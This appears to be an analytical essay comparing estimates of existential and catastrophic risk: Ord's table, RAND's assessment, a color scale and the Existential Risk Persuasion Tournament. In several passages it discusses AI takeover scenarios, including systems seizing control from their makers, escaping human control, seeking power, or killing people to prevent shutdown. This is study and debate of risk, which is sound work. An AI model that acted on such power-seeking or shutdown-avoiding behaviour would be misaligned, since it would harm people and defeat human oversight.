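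He is right about extinction. He is less convincing when he says RAND clearly concluded that climate change poses no catastrophic risk to health, because that conclusion depends less on climate science than on counting only the loss of a quarter of humanity as a catastrophe. Willis and colleagues call this "a very high bar" and say there is no accepted threshold. They also discuss a definition of global catastrophe that requires only 10 million deaths. At 529,000 deaths a year, climate change would kill 10 million people in about 19 years, but it would take almost 3,800 years to kill 2 billion, about a quarter of humanity. The lower threshold has problems too, since cancer kills about 10 million people every year, and Willis and colleagues think it was meant for sudden events.

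Pielke's more practical suggestion was to update the assessment every year or two. The law doesn't require the next one until around the end of 2033. A ten-year gap may be reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose risk RAND expects to stay the same, but it is far too long for AI, because the AI chapter already describes a much earlier generation of systems.

The empty cells may also affect what the government does in the meantime. Willis and colleagues recommend that countries plan for risks that have adequate evidence and fund research on those that don't. Officials could take this as a reason to study AI but prepare for asteroids, although RAND gives the worst asteroids a chance of about 1 in 300,000 over 30 years. To guard against this, the RAND team also recommends strategies that work tolerably well across many possible futures and that governments can change as they learn more. For example,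 stronger emergency services and more resilient power supplies would help after a pandemic, a cyberattack or a limited nuclear war, whichever is most likely, but they would help much less against an AI system that had permanently escaped human control.

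## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

Willis and colleagues gave no likelihood for AI because they considered it too uncertain. Toby Ord also thought it very uncertain, but he published a figure anyway. His book *The Precipice* (2020) contains estimates of the chance that each of 11 dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. His table is the best-known ranking of its kind. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, went through most of the rows with him, and Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, discusses the others:

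| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology and dystopias | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
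| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1 billion |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's table uses a cardinal scale, unlike the UK's grid or the Davos survey. He rates AI as 100 times more likely than nuclear war to end humanity's prospects.

### How Ord reached the figures

The estimates for natural dangers have the firmest basis. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or roughly 1 in 500 million. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have been 82%. The argument also covers undiscovered natural dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites a similar calculation that puts the natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1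 in 8,700 per century. It also cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilization may be fragile in ways this record does not reflect.

Dangers that people create have no such record. Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics more than 300 times as high as the risk from natural ones. His reason is that a natural virus evolves to spread, not to kill its hosts, whereas a weapons program or an apocalyptic cult may want to kill as many people as possible. This is a good reason to rate engineered pandemics higher, but it doesn't show why the risk should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300.

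Ord estimated the risk from AI at 10% by multiplying a roughly 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He argued that humans, rather than orangutans, control the planet because of their intelligence and ability to work together, and that more intelligent machines would take away this advantage. Someone could accept this argument and the 50% estimate but put the chance of losing control at 2%, which would make the overall risk 1%. Ord wrote in the book that AI would be a key global priority even at that level of risk.

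Ord was open about how subjective his estimates were. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect the evidence in the book to compel anyone to accept his numbers. He gave them because a reader who saw only the word "serious" could not tell whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. That is a sensible reason, but unlike the EPA's staff in 1987, Ord did not have to persuade any colleagues.

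Ord warned in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". By that standard, the risk from AI could be anywhere from 3.3% to 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1.1% to 10%. These ranges overlap, so it is uncertain which risk ranks first. AI's rank above nuclear war is more certain, because the bottom of its range is about 11 times the top of the range for nuclear war. Aird thinks a factor of 3 is surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

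Aird also points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes control against its makers' wishes, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow transfer of power to machines. If the 1 in 10 covers only the seizure of control, Ord must think the total risk from AI is higher.

The figures also include a forecast of how people will respond. Ord thought the total risk would be about 1 in 3 if humanity kept mostly ignoring these dangers. He halved it because he expected near misses and better evidence to prompt action. A danger could therefore rank low either because it is mild or because Ord expects people to deal with it. An official deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know what would happen without the regulation. Ord suggested that 1 in 3 might be the better headline figure.

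### Checking the total

Humanity gets through the century only if it avoids all 11 catastrophes. If they are independent, the chance of this is the product of the separate chances of avoiding each one. Without the two smallest risks, which make no visible difference, this is:

(1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/30)² × (1 − 1/50) × (1 − 1/1,000)³ × (1 − 1/10,000)² ≈ 0.822

The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6.

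Independence means that whether one catastrophe happens does not affect the chances of the others. This is probably false, because governments that cooperate well would reduce the danger from both AI and engineered pandemics. The catastrophes would then tend to occur in the same possible futures, which would lower the total. At the extreme, if the others could happen only in futures where AI would cause a catastrophe anyway, the total would be 10%. If no two could happen in the same future, the risks would add up to 19%. This may be the more natural reading, since humanity can go extinct only once. The total must lie between 10% and 19%, which limits how much the independence assumption matters.

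Removing AI from the table lowers the total risk from 17.8% to 8.7%, while removing both nuclear war and climate change lowers it only to 17.7%.

Ord's table assigns unforeseen dangers the same probability as engineered pandemics, although nobody can investigate a danger that nobody has thought of. Leaving the row out would be worse, because that would imply that no new dangers will appear. One example is "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which have no separate row in the table. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on them, fearing that they could get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

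### Later revisions and an earlier survey

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed the four best-known risks. He concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded his earlier estimates so heavily that none of the changes was large enough to alter them.

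On climate change, Ord pointed out that emissions were well below the worst path scientists had modeled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Lower emissions reduced the danger, while the narrower range showed that it had never been as great as people feared. On nuclear war, he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the loss of a donor that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.

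Ord found pandemics harder to judge. Several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He was worried about the AI race between the largest technology companies but encouraged by governments' new interest in AI. He also noted that language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, so the difficulty was now "making them care" rather than teaching them ethics.

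In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. He also favored a moratorium on superintelligence. He gave no new estimate of the risk, but the date suggests that the first of his two numbers for AI has risen. If the first number were now 90% and the second were still 20%, the AI row would be 18%, though he may have changed the second number too.

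Ord's total is close to the result of an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom conducted in July 2008 at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Their medians for particular causes included 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. The participants were more pessimistic than Ord, because their similar figure covered only extinction and a slightly shorter period.

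The two estimates agree on the total but differ widely on individual risks. The 2008 group thought nuclear war ten times as likely to cause extinction as Ord did, and AI half as likely. It also rated nanotechnology as likely as AI to do so, while Ord included nanotechnology among the "other" dangers, which he put at 1 in 50. The estimates are not independent, since Ord worked in Oxford alongside the people who ran the survey.

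### The weight of future generations

Ranking dangers by probability alone makes sense only if all the outcomes are about equally bad, because the most likely danger then also has the largest expected loss. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, make the same point about threats whose severity is fixed at human extinction.

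The case for singling out such outcomes is that extinction kills everyone alive and also prevents all later generations from existing. Suppose that one hazard will certainly kill 100 million people this century, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the second hazard's expected toll is 8 million, so the first is about 12 times as bad. The two would be equally bad if extinction ended or prevented 100 billion lives, 92 billion of them future people. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in roughly 700 years. Anyone who counts future people equally, and expects humanity to last longer than that if it avoids extinction, should rank the second hazard as worse.

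Assuming a longer future gives much more extreme results. Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. This follows if the future could contain 10 million billion people, since a hundred-millionth of that number is 100 million.

The existential risk from AI can be a priority without any of this. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had worried more about climate change, joined an advisory panel for a new institute on AI safety in 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) notes that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure includes only people alive now and is based on a cut of a tenth of a percentage point. If a 10% risk were instead cut by a thousandth of its size, the expected number of lives saved would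 be about 800,000.

The ranking depends more on whether future generations are counted. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study that estimated over 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine after smoke blocked the sunlight, though other scientists expect much less smoke. If such a war had a 10% chance of happening this century, its expected toll would be 500 million. Ord's 10% for AI gives an expected toll of 800 million if every such catastrophe killed everyone. Measured by expected deaths among people now alive, AI would be less than twice as bad as nuclear war, but on Ord's scale it is 100 times as bad because the scale excludes wars whose survivors can rebuild.

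### Objections to that weight

Some ethicists can reject the argument at the start because they do not count people who will never exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a more political objection, that concern for hypothetical future lives draws attention away from catastrophes already happening to marginalized and indigenous peoples. This is a fair criticism of a ranking that ignores a war with 5 billion deaths. It has less force against reducing the risk of extinction, because extinction would kill those peoples too. Ord also prefers to avoid multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers. He thinks most people can see that it would be terrible to lose every tradition that anyone has tried to protect.

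Other critics fear that such high stakes could justify almost anything, including pre-emptive war or authoritarian government. Ord's defenders can answer that, by his definition, a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe. But a government that thought its emergency powers were temporary would not think that definition applied to it.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the value of future people for the sake of argument and objects to how it combines with high estimates of risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model that Ord developed with Thomas Adamczewski. In the simplest version, every century has the same value v and the same risk r, so humanity's expected future is worth:

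v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to r(1 − f), the value rises by fv. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 1 in 6 or 1 in 6,000. A higher risk gives people more risk to remove this century, but it also makes a later catastrophe more likely to wipe out whatever they save. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, the gain is fv/r, so a higher risk weakens the case for action.

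Ord replies that the present danger is temporary. He calls this period the Precipice and thinks it can last only a few centuries, because humanity will either destroy itself or learn to control the risks. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Halving this century's risk is then worth (1/2) × (1/6) × 10,000, or about 833 centuries, instead of the half century it would be worth if the risk stayed at 1 in 6. The argument for giving extinction overwhelming weight therefore depends on a forecast about the distant future, which a high estimate of today's risk does not support.

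Even 1 in 10,000 may be too pessimistic for later centuries. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* objects that a constant risk of this size would give humanity practically no chance of lasting 10 billion years. The commenter finds this absurd, but there is no track record to check it against.

### Better and worse ways to make the numbers

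Beard, Rowe and Fox examined 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods behind these claims by how well they use the evidence, how they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply them, and how useful the results are for policy. No method was best on all four criteria. The "doomsday argument", for example, estimates how long humanity will last by assuming that people alive today are at a typical point in its history. It needs almost no data, but one version implies a 20% chance of extinction within a century, while another implies a chance of less than 2.5% within 5,100 years.

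Methods that use more data can be just as unreliable. Two groups of researchers estimated the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Beard and colleagues also found that researchers often cite poor estimates when better ones exist. They recommend wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. This would have exposed Ord's 20% to people who disagreed with it, though it would not have produced a base rate for AI.

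Baum's reply, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, separates each estimate into the chance that an event happens and the chance that, if it does, its effects are severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. A 1 in 1,000 risk from nuclear war could mean a 10% chance of war and a 1% chance that civilization never recovers from it, or a 50% chance of war and a 0.2% chance of no recovery. People with either view would write the same number in Ord's table, but those with the first have more reason to work on helping survivors recover, and those with the second on preventing war.

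Baum also argued that easier methods generally give worse results, and that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. If a precaution is cheap and would help under any plausible estimate, more analysis may waste effort. Beard, Rowe and Fox largely agreed, but they thought researchers could still easily make their methods more rigorous and easier to use.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects the use of such forecasts for AI. The essay points out that governments have to prioritize and do not worry much about alien invasions, which Ord lists among his "other" dangers. But a government that funds AI safety and ignores aliens is already relying on a rough probability. The criticism is better taken as a reason not to treat Ord's 10% estimate for AI as a measurement.

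Ranking uncertain estimates also tends to put overestimated risks at the top. Suppose that ten dangers each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and that each estimate is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 98% chance that at least one estimate will be ten times too high, which would put that danger at the top of the list at 1 in 100. This doesn't show that Ord overestimated the risk from AI, because he may have allowed for weak evidence when he chose his figure, but it is a reason to check that estimate, the highest in his table, more carefully than the others.

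### Dangers in combination

A table with one row per danger also suggests that each acts alone. Beard and colleagues observe that a global catastrophe usually requires an initial event, a breakdown that spreads the damage, and a failure to stop it. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, for instance, struck a world already stressed by enormous volcanic eruptions in India.

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that most of the dangers people discuss are unlikely to wipe out humanity on their own. The review finds no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do so, and it cites researchers who considered extinction from an engineered pathogen alone extremely unlikely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Combinations of dangers are more plausible, because a country recovering from nuclear war would be badly placed to contain a new disease, and people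 who had lost their food and power supplies might not survive a second disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks it would be very hard for several dangers together to cause total extinction.

Ord partly allowed for this by estimating the effect of "risk factors", which make other dangers worse. He thought that war between great powers contributes more than one percentage point to existential risk this century, over ten times the figure in his row for nuclear war. Most of that contribution must be counted in other rows, for example because countries at war might build dangerous pathogens or rush to deploy AI. An official who saw only the table would greatly underestimate the value of preventing such a war. RAND's researchers stressed that AI can also be a risk factor.

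### A color scale for extinction

Before Ord's book appeared, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, criticized the 19% from the Oxford survey as over-precise and proposed a six-color scale instead. They based it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is, given its size and its chance of hitting the Earth.

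| Color | Chance of human extinction within 100 years | Matching level of action | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | War footing | A larger Cuban missile crisis |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control, strict regulation | Unaligned AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects as large as the one that built the atomic bomb | Nuclear war, synthetic biology |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programs, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanoes, natural pandemics, global warming |
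| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroids |
| White | Less than 0.00001% | None | The sun becoming a red giant |

Most color bands span a factor of 100. Ord's later estimates would mostly fall into the same bands, although his 10% for AI is exactly on the border between orange and red, and his figures for nuclear war and climate change are on the border between yellow and orange.

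Turchin and Denkenberger are less clear about AI than the color suggests. Their second table, which also shows the size of each catastrophe, gives unaligned AI a probability of 1–10%, which would normally be orange. The table lists it as a danger to all life on Earth, and their rules allow a more severe outcome to raise the color. They also suggest that experts could agree to call AI red even if they cannot estimate its probability. The color alone therefore doesn't show whether the risk is above 10%, the outcome is especially severe or data are lacking.

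The link between colors and actions is also doubtful. Turchin and Denkenberger argue for broad bands partly because 5% and 25% chances of an asteroid impact would call for nearly the same precautions. But their own scale puts 5% in orange, which calls for a very large research project, and 25% in red, which calls for rationing and population control.

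## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected the kind of estimates Toby Ord had made from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions. It offered participants money for changing one another's minds. The two groups ranked the dangers differently, and their estimates were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI.

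### How the tournament worked

The institute worked with the company Good Judgment to recruit the superforecasters, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (XPT is short for the tournament's name). The institute found the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organizations that work on existential risk.

Participants debated 59 questions, ranging from the price of hydrogen to human extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages and uses its results to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes. Each person first made forecasts alone, then joined an online team of either superforecasters or experts. The organizers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and revised their forecasts again. After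 a fourth stage, which ended on 31 October 2022, the organizers calculated each group's median forecast.

For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. An ordinary forecasting contest pays people whose predictions come true, but participants would have to wait 78 years for the 2100 results, and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. Under reciprocal scoring, if the superforecasters' median is 0.4%, someone who guessed 0.5% beats someone who guessed 5%, whatever either of them believes about the risk itself. The organizers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

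Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters who used it were as accurate as those who predicted the outcomes directly, and both did better than a control group. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works for events decades away. If everyone in a group makes the same mistake, they will all still score well.

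The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Both definitions differ from Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe. A nuclear war that killed a fifth of humanity in a year would be a catastrophe under the tournament's definition, but Ord would not count it if the survivors could rebuild. Ord would count a permanent AI takeover that left a million people alive, but it would not be extinction under the tournament's definition. If the takeover killed hardly anyone, it would not be a catastrophe under that definition either. The extinction question covered any extinction caused by AI, so the forecasts do not separate misalignment from malicious use.

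### Two rankings for 2100

The institute published its results in several parts. Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI forecasts with its staff, and Williams the ones on pathogens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* covers nuclear weapons, and the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the totals. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

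| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups rated AI the most likely cause of extinction, about five times as likely as nuclear weapons. Hadshar writes that the superforecasters agreed with Ord about the ratios between risks, but Ord rated the risk from AI 100 times as high as the risk from nuclear war.

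Most of the other positions differ between superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the most likely cause of a catastrophe, while the experts' estimates were highest for AI. For extinction, the experts' estimates were higher for engineered pathogens than for nuclear weapons, but superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about seven times as likely a cause as engineered pathogens.

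Specialists in each danger supplied the experts' figure for it, so the experts' columns are not really rankings by one panel. About 30 people answered for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only 7 for pathogens, which makes the pathogen median one person's answer. If the pathogen specialists happened to be more pessimistic people than the nuclear specialists, engineered pathogens would rank too high. Williams reports that every kind of expert considered biological risks the least likely of the three human-made dangers to cause extinction, but the specialists' medians contradict this.

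The pathogen forecasts also came from a separate survey. The institute's funders feared that discussing how to kill billions of people with a disease would produce dangerous information, so participants gave their forecasts without debating them. Climate change has no row because the organizers asked about temperatures and clean technology but not about a climate catastrophe.

Even among superforecasters, whether AI or nuclear weapons ranks first depends on how the harm is counted. In their median forecasts, AI has a 0.38% chance of killing practically everyone and a further 1.75% chance of causing a smaller catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, the figures are 0.074% and about 3.9%. If each smaller catastrophe killed exactly 10% of 8 billion people, the expected deaths would be about 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear weapons. If each killed 20%, they would be about 58 million for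 AI and 69 million for nuclear weapons. The expected deaths are equal at about 14%, and the tournament's forecasts are not detailed enough to show whether smaller catastrophes would kill more or less than that.

The organizers also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction by AI differed by a factor of eight. A third question asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything yet, and in the final survey superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar's explanation is that superforecasters thought AI was underfunded relative to the size of the risk. A ranking of risks by size can therefore differ from a ranking of where to add resources.

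### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. If participants had been calmly weighing the same evidence, four months of discussion should have brought them closer together. Karger and colleagues suspect that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would be able to prove their forecasts for 2100 wrong for a very long time.

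The format may have made persuasion harder. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants complained that typed threads were a poor way to settle such complex questions and that teams consisted of a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. One wrote that feedback often took more than a week, and by then it was hard to remember the original argument. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which removed many of the people who might have persuaded the other side.

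The groups' forecasts on engineered pathogens moved apart. Superforecasters' median probability of extinction fell by a factor of about ten between the first survey and the last, while the experts' rose slightly. But 14 biological specialists answered the first survey and 7 answered the last, so the experts' median may have risen only because of who dropped out.

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study with people who already disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. According to the institute's summary, 11 "AI skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "AI concerned" participants took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as an exploration of this method's limits.

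Again, opinions moved little. The journalist Dylan Matthews reasonably concludes that the gap does not come from a lack of information or of exposure to the other side's arguments, because the participants had plenty of both. One difference was about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from a careers organization, even some skeptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. They may expect AI to develop more slowly, or society to have longer to adapt, without thinking that advanced AI is safe.

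A survey after the main tournament points the same way. Some questions asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here meant AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the world as much, had arrived by 2070:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
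| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The gap shrinks when both groups assume the same date for AGI, and further when their forecasts cover another century. Hadshar infers from the first two rows that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by AI once they assumed AGI. This is doubtful because the later questions asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from all causes were also 1% and 6%, so some or all of the increase may come from including other causes.

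The participants also disagreed about what would happen after AGI arrived, and the teams had no experiment that could settle the question. Skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI system might use up resources people need, or kill people to prevent a shutdown, and that it would only have to succeed once.

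### Whether experts know more or worry more

AI experts may give higher figures because they understand AI better, or because people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers and to sign up for a tournament about extinction. Both explanations could be true, and the results can help test each one.

Specialist knowledge was probably not the main reason experts gave nuclear catastrophe a higher probability than superforecasters did. Nuclear specialists gave a median of 8% by 2100, while superforecasters gave 4%. Experts on other subjects, such as AI and disease, also gave 8%, though they presumably know no more about missiles than superforecasters do. Knowledge may have mattered more for nuclear extinction, for which the nuclear specialists' median was 0.55% and the other experts' was 0.19%. But people who study existential risk in general gave 0.7%.

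Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Knowing how neural networks work cannot explain why someone gives a high estimate for nuclear weapons. A general tendency to expect danger explains it better, although people might acquire that tendency by studying catastrophes rather than have it before choosing a field. Asking students for their estimates before they specialize, and again years later, would help to show which is true.

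Attendance at effective altruism meetups is direct evidence that the tournament attracted an unusual group of experts. About 42% of the experts had attended one, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement encourages people to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a major danger. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggests that joining a tournament on existential risk was a much stranger choice for an academic than for a superforecaster, who already enjoyed such contests. The experts who accepted may therefore have been especially open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter proposed recruiting academics from unrelated subjects to see whether they also gave high figures.

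Selection of this kind makes agreement among 30 experts much weaker evidence than agreement among 30 people who reached the same view independently. The experts may still be right, since someone who decides that AI is dangerous and then goes to work on the problem may have based that decision on good evidence.

The superforecasters were a selected group too. They earned the title mostly on questions about politics and economics over a year or two, where the best guess is often that nothing dramatic will happen. A habit of making that guess could lead them to underestimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

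Reciprocal scores seem to favor the superforecasters, but it isn't obvious that they measure skill at predicting what will happen by 2100. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every danger. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by AI, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Karger and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. But superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, who, as Hadshar points out, are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

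Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They regard this as a sign that people hold bolder views when nobody can check them. They may be right, but someone who sincerely thinks the danger will begin in 2050 would forecast the same way.

The format of the questions could also have affected the size of the estimates. In a parallel survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organizers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. The two versions may also have differed in the examples they gave. A member of the institute's staff, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts because they were used to probabilities or had already formed a view. Even a thousandfold effect would turn 3% into 0.003%, though it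 might not change the ranking of the risks.

Selection and temperament probably explain more of the gap than technical knowledge does, because the experts were also gloomier about subjects they had not studied. But the AI experts had better judgment on one important question, how fast AI would improve.

### The forecasts that have come due

By September 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting questions, apparently counting each date and sub-question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, or standard tests, and the fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

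| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised by each of the four results, by a factor of between two and four. The results are far from independent, since one underlying improvement in language models could have raised all four scores. Multiplying the factors would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence. The evidence is closer to that from a single question, which is enough to prefer the experts on the speed of AI but not to dismiss the superforecasters altogether.

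The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about green technology, though they had been more accurate about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, but both groups expected faster change than the superforecasters did.

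Across all the questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, and a rule that always predicts no change will score well until a catastrophe occurs.

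The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on extinction risk by 2100. The accuracy results therefore favor neither the superforecasters' lower estimates nor the experts' higher ones. The overall accuracy score combined questions about AI benchmarks, nuclear stockpiles and hydrogen prices, so it was an imprecise measure of anyone's judgment about AI.

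Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, because some of them had doubted that advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. The size of the increase depends on what they think AGI would do. If the 1% they gave in the survey after the tournament is a fair guide, their estimates would remain well below the experts' even if they were certain AGI would arrive by 2070. The organizers will have more evidence in 2030, when they can check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

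### Estimates since 2022

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures for AI are badly out of date, although the Lancet Commission still used them for its ranking in October 2026. Hadshar lists other estimates of the probability of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI. They range from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000, though their definitions and dates differ slightly.

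The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate shows where such numbers can come from. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build powerful AI agents that can plan by 2070, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that systems which do not seek power would be much harder to build, and 65% that some systems would then seek power in very damaging ways. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is:

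0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe lower, at 5%, because humanity might still regain control. Halving any one of these figures halves the result, and none of them has a base rate.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about a narrower danger. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median specialist gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if language models reached a certain standard on a test of biological skill. That increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. This forecast is probably a better guide for policy than a forecast of extinction, since anyone can check whether the models have passed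 the test. It covers malicious use or accidents more than misalignment.

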